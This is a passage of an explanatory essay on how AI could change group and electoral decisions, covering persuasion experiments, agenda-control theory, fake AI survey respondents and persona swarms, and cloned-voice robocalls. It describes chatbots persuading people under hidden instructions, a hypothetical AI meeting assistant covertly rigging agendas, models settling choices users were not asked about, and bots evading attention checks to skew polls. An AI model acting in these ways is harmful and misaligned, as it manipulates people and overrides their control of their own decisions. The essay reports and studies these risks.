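If a chatbot changes people's views by supplying many facts, the same method might also get them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments on 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part twice. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950.

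Each participant was randomly given one of eight real petitions, such as the Electoral Reform Society's call for seats in parliament to match how people vote. They rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. Then they chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model that had hidden instructions to get them to sign. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button.

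Unlike in Google DeepMind's experiments, everyone saw the petition the model had argued for, so people could sign it without changing their minds.

Signing rose in both experiments, and so did the other actions. All figures are differences from the control group.

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
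| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (8p) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result is fragile because it loses statistical significance without the petition on child poverty. Attitudes changed too, with support for the petitions rising by 0.15 standard deviations in March 2026. The standard deviation here measures how widely people's starting answers varied.

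The conversations changed both beliefs and behaviour on average. To find out whether the two changed together, the researchers compared different versions of the conversation. The September experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and each version had an average effect on support and on signing. If people signed because they had come to support the petition, the versions that raised support most should also have raised signing most. But the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the March experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

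Giving people facts about the issue changed their views but didn't raise signing more than other strategies did. In September, instructing the model to supply facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen instructions, but it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the random set. In March, the same strategy was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model pick from all the other strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge (20.6).

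The conversations also changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. The researchers checked whether this was only because supporters had little room to move up the scale, and concluded it wasn't. Political scientists call winning over the unconvinced *persuasion* and getting sympathisers to act *mobilisation*. For the charity's trustees, persuasion would be changing the treasurer's mind about the sale, and mobilisation would be getting a trustee who already opposes it to turn up and vote.

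### How strong is the evidence for a gap?

The two correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on few data points. The September figure uses 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 under a standard approximation. The March figure uses eight, which gives an interval of about −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals are compatible with a fairly strong link between attitudes and signing.

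Signing rates also varied little between strategies, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. The rates for the March strategies spanned only 7.5 percentage points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, each rate had a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The strategies differed by more than chance would explain, but this much noise still pulls a correlation towards zero.

The correlations also compare strategies rather than individual people. They could be close to zero even if everyone who came to agree with a petition became more likely to sign it, as long as the strategies that changed fewer minds got signatures in other ways. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that people's beliefs have no bearing on what they sign.

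Some of the eight March strategies produced no significant change in attitudes, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would have judged some of these conversations ineffective.

That still doesn't show that a chatbot can get people to act against their beliefs. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition, so their action matched their view. Some participants may also have changed a belief that the attitude questions didn't cover, such as whether one more signature makes any difference. Signing also took little effort, since participants were already being paid for their time and the form was in front of them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to more serious decisions, such as vaccination, or to people who aren't paid to talk to a chatbot.

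### When AI did better on both

Later experiments seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with a total of 18,978 conversations. The AI models were better at changing attitudes and at raising money.

In the attitude experiments, the AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9. Its advantage came largely from writing faster and at greater length. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

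In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

This fits the petition results better than it seems. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told the models to supply facts about the issue. In the donation experiment, they switched to facts about what a gift achieves, because the petition experiments had suggested that this works better for getting people to act. The participants and topic also differed. The experiments therefore show that AI can beat professionals at both tasks with suitable instructions, but not that people gave money because their attitudes had changed.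 They also suggest that the right kind of facts may move people to act, so the petition study shouldn't be read as showing that facts never do.

Both effects faded over time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1 to divide, and their earlier conversations with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

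The fading of a belief change matters more for some actions than for others. A signature on a petition still counts if the signer loses interest the next day, but a voter who changes their mind in spring has to stay convinced until the election for the change to affect their vote.

### From individual effects to an election result

Suppose one candidate has 49,000 votes and the other has 51,000. If 1,000 of the leader's voters switch sides, each takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the challenger, and the result is a tie at 50,000. One more makes it 50,001 to 49,999. The challenger could instead find new voters among supporters who would have stayed at home. Each of them adds only one vote, so 2,000 produce a tie and 2,001 win the election, 51,001 to 51,000. (Keeping 2,001 of the leader's supporters at home would also work.)

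A challenger who trails by *m* votes must convert more than *m*/2 of the opponent's voters or mobilise more than *m* new supporters. Mobilisation is easier if bringing out a supporter takes less than half the effort of converting an opponent. It would not show up in a survey of whom people prefer, because the new voters already preferred the challenger. Even 1,001 conversions would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, because they amount to 1% of the 100,000 voters and the poll's margin of error is about 3 points.

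A chatbot can only change the votes of people who talk to it. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political estimates that 5% to 10% of people reply to AI campaign texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. That is 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted. If the challenger's campaign texted all 51,000 of the leader's voters, it would have between 255 and 1,020 long conversations. At the vote-switching rates in the *Nature* study, 1 in 25 to 1 in 10, between 10 and 102 of those voters would switch.

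This is far short of 1,001, though it could decide a race with a margin of a few dozen votes. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts stated intentions as votes and assumes that people who answer a campaign's text are as easy to sway as paid participants. It also leaves out the other campaign, which can send its own texts.

General-purpose chatbots don't have the same problem with reach, because voters come to them. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. If the same share of the leader's voters did, that would be 5,100 to 7,650 people, and 204 to 765 of them would change sides at the same switching rates. But every one of those chatbots would have to argue for the challenger, as researchers instructed the chatbots in the experiments to do.

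### Evidence from real elections

Campaigns have already used persuasive chatbots in real elections. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, Defend Our Courts, a political action committee aligned with the Democrats, hired the company Convos to contact voters with an AI assistant. The assistant messaged more than a million people and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the assistant targeted voters the committee had identified as undecided. The committee's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin.

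Taylor's victory doesn't show that the texts worked. About 1% of the people contacted had a conversation. Without a comparable group who received no texts, nobody can tell how those people would otherwise have voted. A large margin also makes it less likely that 10,000 conversations decided the result, even if they changed some votes.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some Americans asked chatbots to research their ballots and help them choose candidates, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The day before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. These reports are evidence that voters were exposed to chatbots' advice, and of how that advice could have changed votes. There doesn't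 yet appear to be a published estimate of how many votes it did change.

A campaign could estimate part of its chatbot's effect on voting by choosing at random which voters the chatbot texts. American states keep records of who voted, so researchers could measure mobilisation directly by comparing turnout between voters who got the texts and voters who didn't. Conversion is harder to measure because the ballot is secret. Researchers would have to ask people how they voted, or randomise the texts by precinct and compare the published vote counts.

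## How can control of the agenda change a result when no one changes their mind?

Someone with *agenda control*, meaning power over which options come to a vote and in what order, can change the result without changing how any member ranks the options. A campaign that persuades or mobilises voters, by contrast, changes the votes that are counted. Agenda control can change a result with as few as three voters and three options.

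### A chair who can get any result

Suppose a committee of three has to choose a supplier from A, B and C. The members rank them from best to worst like this:

- Member 1: A, B, C
- Member 2: B, C, A
- Member 3: C, A, B

In a vote between A and B, A wins by 2 to 1 because members 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C with the votes of members 1 and 2, but C beats A with the votes of members 2 and 3. The majority's preferences form what voting theorists call a *cycle*, although each member's own ranking is consistent.

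The committee votes on two suppliers first, and the winner then runs against the third. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C go first, C wins and then loses to B. The supplier left until the second vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can make any of the three win by choosing the order.

So far the members have voted in each round for whichever supplier they like better, without thinking ahead. Suppose they do think ahead, and A faces B first, with the winner facing C. Everyone can work out that A would lose to C in the final round and that B would beat C, so a first-round vote for A is in effect a vote for C. Member 1 likes C least, and so votes for B even though A is member 1's favourite. Member 2 votes for B anyway, so B wins the first round and then beats C, which won under this order when the members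 didn't think ahead.

| First vote | Held back | Winner without foresight | Winner with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

Even if members look ahead when they vote, the chair can still decide the result, because each supplier wins under one of the orders. A chair who wants C has to hold back A, instead of C, until the final vote.

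Surveys of the members before and after the meeting would show no change in their opinions of the suppliers in any of these cases, even when members look ahead to later votes and the order changes how some of them vote.

### When the order makes no difference

Suppose member 3 ranks the suppliers C, B, A instead. Now B beats A with the votes of members 2 and 3, and beats C with the votes of members 1 and 2. That makes B a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. B wins whether the chair introduces it at the start or later. It also wins if members look ahead to later votes when deciding how to vote, because a majority prefers B to either other outcome.

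Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, state the general result that nobody can change the outcome by altering the agenda if, and only if, there is a Condorcet winner. Their own theorem relates this immunity from agenda control to capture by special interests. The general result applies to majority votes between pairs, with a fixed list of options and no ties. The charity's trustees have only two options, "sell" and "keep", so the assistant has no order to rearrange and would have to change the list instead.

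A Condorcet winner always exists when an odd number of members disagree along a single line, such as how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The winner is the ideal of the middle, or median, member. A proposal to spend more loses to it because the median member and everyone who wants less form a majority. A proposal to spend less loses because the median member and everyone who wants more also form a majority.

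### McKelvey's theorem

Most decisions involve more than one question, such as how much to spend and what to spend it on. In these cases there is usually no Condorcet winner, a policy that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that without a Condorcet winner, all the possible policies belong to one cycle. Someone who controls the agenda can start at any policy and reach any other through a chain of proposals, each of which beats the one before it.

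In one example, three people are dividing £100. Each wants as much as possible, and any money they don't allocate is lost. They start with an almost equal split and vote on three proposals in turn.

| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £34 | £33 | £33 | |
| First | £45 | £0 | £55 | 1 and 3 |
| Second | £46 | £1 | £0 | 1 and 2 |
| Third | £0 | £2 | £1 | 2 and 3 |

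Every proposal passes by 2 votes to 1, and all three people end up worse off than they began. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example, because an agenda can generally reach virtually any point, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative.

The result in the 1979 paper needs only weak assumptions about what people want, but much stronger ones about how they behave. Preferences must be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in policy don't cause sudden jumps in how much someone likes it, and no two people may have matching preferences even over a small range of policies. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be able to make as many proposals as it takes, with no competing proposals. The members must also vote on each proposal as if it were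 the last, as member 1 does in the example by voting for £45 and ending up with nothing.

If members look ahead to later votes, an agenda setter who has to announce the whole list of proposals in advance can't always get what they want. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved this in 1984, and political scientists came to see foresight as a check on agenda control. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) argues that this check depends on the list being fixed, and that the setter regains much of their power if they can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote.

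Their example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z. The setter prefers them in that order, and the group starts at Z, the setter's least favourite. The three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

With a fixed list and voters who look ahead, the best result the setter can get is X. With three rounds and a free choice of proposal in each, the setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three proposals pass. The voters foresee this, but if they reject Y in the first round, the setter still has two rounds left, enough to propose Y again and then X. Their choice in the first round is therefore between ending at W and ending at X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. Yet all three voters prefer Z, the starting point, to W.

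Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds can always get their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. This condition holds for problems like dividing money, and almost always when policies differ in three or more ways. The result also requires a deadline. Earlier work they discuss found that a setter has much less power if the group can keep reopening the question, so a setter may gain from inventing a deadline.

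### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to keep in its fleet. Their paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), recounts that earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members held strong and conflicting views about the rest. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and the chance to design the agenda, which gave them a practical reason to study agendas.

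One meeting can't show how much an agenda matters, because nobody knows what the club would have chosen under a different agenda. So Plott and Levine then tested agendas on committees in a laboratory, paying each participant an amount that depended on which option the committee chose. The payments gave participants a reason to prefer some options over others, whatever anyone said in the meeting. With preferences fixed this way, the experimenters could change the agenda and see whether the decision changed too.

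They concluded that, in some circumstances, it seems possible to "control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda", though they did not yet know how wide the range of circumstances was. Their method provides good evidence that an agenda can change a result without changing what anyone wants. It can't show how often that happens in ordinary meetings, where nobody pays members to keep their preferences and an early vote may change how they feel about a later one.

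### One offer and a bad fallback

Agenda control can be powerful even when there is a Condorcet winner, if the agenda setter can keep that option off the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who want the largest budget they can get and put a single proposal to a public vote. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law.

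Suppose the median voter in a school district wants to spend $10 million, and every voter dislikes a budget more the further it is from their own ideal, whether above or below. If the fallback is $8 million, the median voter will accept anything up to $12 million, which is no further from $10 million than the fallback is. Lower fallbacks let the officials ask for more:

| Fallback | Largest budget that passes |
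|---|---|
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $5 million | $15 million |
| $0 | $20 million |

When the fallback *q* is below the median voter's ideal *m*, the largest budget that passes is 2*m* − *q*. A budget of $10 million would beat any budget in the table, but it never reaches the ballot. The median voter approves $20 million while still thinking $10 million would be right.

Voters can therefore be better off if officials can legally raise some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback and weakens the threat. Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base budgeting", a reform that made programmes justify their whole budget from nothing, could increase the power of the agencies it was meant to restrain. In another of their examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one they approve. If the old bridge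 is bad enough, they approve one that all three think is too expensive.

Oregon offered a test, because its school districts needed voters' approval to raise more than a fallback amount. This amount was based on a district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Current officials hadn't chosen it, because it depended on spending more than half a century earlier, and in many districts it was too low to run the schools.

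Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. Districts with fallback budgets just below that level proposed budgets about 14% higher than those just above it, after allowing for differences such as income and house prices. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 25%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Some Oregon districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected their budgets.

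Rejecting a budget did not get voters a much better offer. The first proposal failed in 42 of the 111 districts. Officials resubmitted the same budget in 16 of those districts and proposed a slightly higher budget in three. They cut it in the other 23, but by more than 2% in only ten. All 42 districts had passed a budget by the fourth vote.

But Oregon is not a pure case of agenda control. The state also gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, and Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Voters therefore thought the fallback was worse than it was, which gave officials more room to ask for high budgets. Nobody needed to change the voters' beliefs, because they were already mistaken. Researchers could find the mistake by asking voters what would happen after a "no" vote, but not by asking only how much they wanted to spend on schools.

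The best evidence that the fallback itself mattered comes from a change in the law. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district whose budget failed could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Agenda control doesn't work equally well everywhere, though. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 districts in New York State, found that officials in large districts behaved more like those in the model, while those in small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

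### Adding and deleting options

In the committee choosing a supplier, the chair could also determine the winner by removing an option instead of setting the order of votes. Removing any one option leaves a single vote between the other two. B beats C if A is removed, C beats A if B is removed, and A beats B if C is removed.

Adding an option can be just as effective under *plurality* voting, where everyone votes for one option and the one with the most votes wins. Imagine nine people filling a university post. Five prefer an economist and four prefer a historian, so the economist wins 5 to 4. Then someone adds a second economist to the shortlist. Three of the five vote for the first economist and two for the second, so the historian wins with four votes, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the original two candidates.

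If the historian's supporters all prefer the first economist to the second, the first economist would beat the historian 5 to 4 and the second economist 7 to 2, which makes the first economist a Condorcet winner who lost. A Condorcet winner is protected against reordering in one-to-one votes, but plurality doesn't use them. Adding another good candidate to the shortlist would also be easy to defend, since few people object to that.

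Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues explain in *Elections with Few Voters* that, under most common voting rules, including plurality, working out which candidates to add or delete to change the result is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But many of these problems become easier when there are few voters. For all the rules Chen and colleagues studied, it is then easy to work out whether adding or deleting individual candidates can stop a particular person from winning.

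Someone in a small group is also most likely to have both the opportunity to change the result through the agenda and the information needed to do it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee with a few members and hundreds of applications. Somebody has to cut the list before the vote, and colleagues who know each other well can often predict each other's votes.

### Do real groups fall into cycles, and can members resist?

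If nearly every group has a Condorcet winner, a chair who can only change the order of votes has little power. The political theorist Gerry Mackie made a similar argument against Riker, who thought cycles were common enough to undermine the idea of a popular will. Ingham (2013) replies that Mackie greatly overstates the case and that there is no solid evidence that deliberation makes cycles rarer.

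It is hard to count how often cycles occur, because finding one requires full rankings and most votes record only people's favourites or a choice between two options. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. But real people don't choose at random. A group whose members all think in terms of more or less spending will have a Condorcet winner, while a group whose members care about different things may not. A setter can also encourage cycles by tying a simple question to an unrelated one, and Ali and colleagues show that such bundling can give the setter more power.

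There are also limits on how far a setter can push a group that does have cycles. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Reaching an extreme result takes a longer and stranger series of proposals. In the £100 example, any member with the right to make proposals could have suggested going back to an equal split.

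So the objection is strong against the more extreme readings of McKelvey's theorem, but much weaker against the other methods. Oregon's officials didn't need a cycle to get larger budgets, and neither did whoever added the second economist. Even where there is a cycle, it doesn't have to go on forever, because the supplier committee's chair needs only two rounds of voting before the meeting ends.

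Members can resist by voting strategically, proposing amendments, insisting on a better fallback or refusing to accept the agenda. All of these require them to notice what is happening, and most require the right to make their own proposals. Even members who notice may do little about it. In a laboratory experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, with a chair deciding the order in some of them. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did, which made them useful allies.

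Changing the rules may work better than relying on members' vigilance. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure in which each member can either propose an option or vote on the options others propose, so no single member controls the list. The paper identifies conditions under which the Condorcet winner wins in a single round. However, this result, like the models of agenda control, assumes that people act strategically.

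### What an AI system could do with an agenda

An AI system that prepares a group's meetings could use any of these methods. When it drafts the options, it could leave out the likely winner or split a popular proposal in two. When it plans the meeting, it could decide which amendment comes last. When it writes a motion, it could specify what happens if the motion fails. It could do all this without saying anything false. If it also redrafts the next motion after every vote, it has the kind of control Ali and colleagues describe, which a secretary working from a printed agenda lacks.

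An assistant that reads the members' messages may also be able to predict how they rank the options. With 20 applicants, there are 1,140 possible shortlists of three, and a computer could use those predictions to work out the winner from each in a fraction of a second. The predictions might be wrong, and a model that could do this might never try.

Groups have already begun to use AI to draft options. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with hundreds of participants that used a language model-based process to write five statements representing Americans' views on how chatbots should adapt to their users. The pilot is evidence that AI can draft a slate of options, but not that it would bias one, because the process aimed to represent opinions proportionally. *Agora* (2026) cites a review that lists help with agenda-setting among eleven possible uses of AI in citizens'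 assemblies.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an AI system set a human group's agenda and compared the decision with what the same group would have chosen under another agenda. Recent experiments with AI discussion facilitators, such as *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), vary how the AI moderates but not the options. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether models vote insincerely when it would benefit them, but does not have them set the agenda.

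The closest test concerns the counting rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked each model to recommend one option for both people. In one case, the first person rated option C 1 and option D 4, while the second rated C 9 and D 4. C had the highest total of the five options, at 10 against 8 for D, but D had the highest minimum rating, at 4. Du used 1,200 sets of ratings in which the option with the highest total was not the one with the highest minimum. Half of the sets were artificial, and half came from a database of film ratings.

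When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models picked a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases, settling a question that the users might have wanted to settle themselves. When the user asked to keep that decision, the models almost never picked an option, and nearly always explained what each approach would lead to and asked which one to use. An explicit instruction was enough to change their behaviour, at least in this simple setting.

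The choice of model also mattered. On the artificial ratings, when the prompt left the decision open, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so the differences don't come from mistakes in arithmetic. The models also weren't following a consistent policy. When Du reran an identical prompt, the chosen option changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

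In Du's experiment the ratings stayed fixed, so a different recommendation couldn't have come from a change in anyone's preferences. But the models had no goal of their own, and the ratings came from a database or a random number generator, not from people making a decision together. The results show that models will fill a gap in the procedure without being asked to, but not that a model would exploit the gap to get a particular result.

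Agenda control may also work on AI systems that choose for people. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for customers in a simulated market. The agents tended to accept early offers and generally made worse choices when they had more businesses to choose from. Someone who decides which offers reach such an agent, and in what order, could change what it buys without changing what the customer wants.

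## How can adding, removing or regrouping voters change a result?

*Vote dilution* lowers the weight of some people's votes or voices by adding, removing or regrouping participants. Unlike agenda control, it can change a result while the options stay the same. If the charity's chair appoints two new trustees who oppose selling the building, the 3 to 2 vote for the sale becomes a 4 to 3 vote against it, even though the original five trustees vote the same way as before.

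### Adding respondents to a poll

Adding voters is difficult where an official register lists who may vote, but much easier where anyone can sign up online. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI system built to fill in online surveys while posing as a person. The system gives a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented age, education, income, home state and party, and a memory of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. Other software reads the survey page, waits as long as a person would need to read each question, moves the mouse and types with occasional mistakes.

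Survey companies use attention checks to catch bots and careless people. Westwood's system passed 99.8% of them, with 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. Completing tasks too hard for most people, such as writing computer code or reciting the US Constitution, would have given it away, and it declined 97.7% of them.

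Westwood then added an instruction to favour one party. Without it, 38.3% of the invented respondents chose the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election. That share rose to 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents they reported hardly changed, so a pollster checking the sample's party balance would have seen nothing odd.

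Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and found that between 10 and 52 fake responses, depending on the poll, would have reversed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 16 fake respondents who all choose the trailing candidate produce a tie, and 17 put that candidate ahead. In general, reversing a lead of *L* points among *n* respondents takes more than *nL*/100 fakes. The number is almost the same if the fakes replace real respondents instead of being added to the sample, because the people they replace are split nearly evenly between the candidates.

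A one-point lead in a poll that size is well within the margin of error, so a careful reader would have called the race a tie both before and after the attack. Westwood calculates that 55 to 97 fake responses would push the new leader outside the margin of error. Both ends of that range are 45 higher than in the first estimate. Those 45 responses add about 2.8 points, roughly the margin that pollsters report for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide, so a lead clearly beyond chance would take about 100 to 140 fake responses, which is still a small number.

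Averaging many polls only partly protects against fake respondents. Westwood simulated an attacker who adds fake respondents to five of ten polls, each with 1,500 respondents. Thirty fakes in each of the five polls shift the gap between candidates by about two points in those polls and by about one point in the ten-poll average. This is enough to erase a narrow lead without making any single poll look strange.

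This evidence is weakest on whether an attacker could get fakes into a real poll. Westwood did not try this, and most of the answers came straight from the model without passing through a survey website, although Westwood did show that the whole process works. An attacker also needs accounts that the survey company will select. If the company invites one in twenty of its members to a poll, getting 17 fakes in takes about 340 accounts. Westwood thinks that polls anyone can join are most at risk, and that polls that recruit through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

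Fake responses can also distort a poll when nobody intends them to. A survey that pays $1.50 costs about $0.05 to complete with a commercial model, so fraudsters can profit from submitting fakes. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's AI respondents preferred the Democratic candidate by 56.3% to 38.3%. At that rate, about 90 fakes submitted only for money would cancel a Republican's 16-person lead.

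No respondent's beliefs change in any of these cases. Readers' beliefs may change once the poll is published, for example if donors give up on a candidate who seems to be losing. Some institutions also act on polls directly, as when a broadcaster uses them to decide who may take part in a debate. Fake responses can then change the decision even if no reader changes their mind.

### Invented majorities

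Polls, likes, petition signatures and comments (including comments to regulators) can all give an impression of how much support something has. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities over time and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. These agents adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older botnets were easier to detect because they posted near-identical messages. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could look like many independent people who happen to agree.

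A swarm of AI personas can change both a count and people's impressions of what others believe. Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan for their street, 40 in favour and 60 against, and 30 AI personas then add comments in favour. The count is now 70 to 60 for the plan. If the council finds and deletes the personas' comments, the count returns to 40 to 60.

Suppose that 12 of the opponents read the comments, conclude that most of their neighbours like the plan, and decide to support it. Deleting the personas leaves 52 in favour and 48 against, so the plan still wins. Alternatively, suppose that 25 opponents still dislike the plan but decide that they are outnumbered and withdraw their comments. Deleting the personas then leaves 40 in favour and 35 against, so the plan wins although nobody's opinion of it has changed. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need the count with and without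 the personas, each resident's view of the plan, and each resident's guess about what the others think.

Schroeder and colleagues say that their claims are conditional and that much depends on how platforms are designed. They also report that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations.

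A smaller operation came to light in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). This shows that AI personas can get past editors. Publication alone doesn't show whether the stories changed what readers thought, or what they thought other people thought.

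### Keeping voters at home

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of residents got a phone call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their vote for the November election, although they could vote in both, and warned that voting in the primary would only help the Republicans.

The calls targeted beliefs about whether to vote, without criticising Biden or praising a rival. A survey asking recipients which candidate they preferred would probably have found no change, but a survey asking whether they planned to vote might have found one.

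No one appears to have published an estimate of how many people stayed home because of the calls. Researchers with the list of phone numbers could check it against state turnout records, but the comparison would be misleading if the caller had picked people who were already unusually likely or unlikely to vote. Biden won anyway as a write-in candidate, with about 64% of the vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, received a $6 million federal fine. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

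Most of the cloned voices reported before the 2026 midterms were meant to steal money and personal data. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that scammers were imitating candidates and setting up fake voter registration pages. This fraud could still reduce turnout by accident, because someone who fills in a fake form may wrongly believe they have registered. Chatbots might not help people recognise a cloned voice. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had generated it themselves.

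Most of what is known about AI in those midterms concerns persuasion. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. As with the chatbot texts in Wisconsin, the results alone don't show what difference the ads made. They also don't show what a large campaign of calls like those in New Hampshire would do, because the ads weren't trying to make people stay at home.

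### Regrouping the same voters

Regrouping voters can change a result without adding or removing any. Suppose 50 people vote in five districts of ten, and each district elects one representative. Twenty support party X and 30 support party Y. The table shows three ways of drawing the districts.

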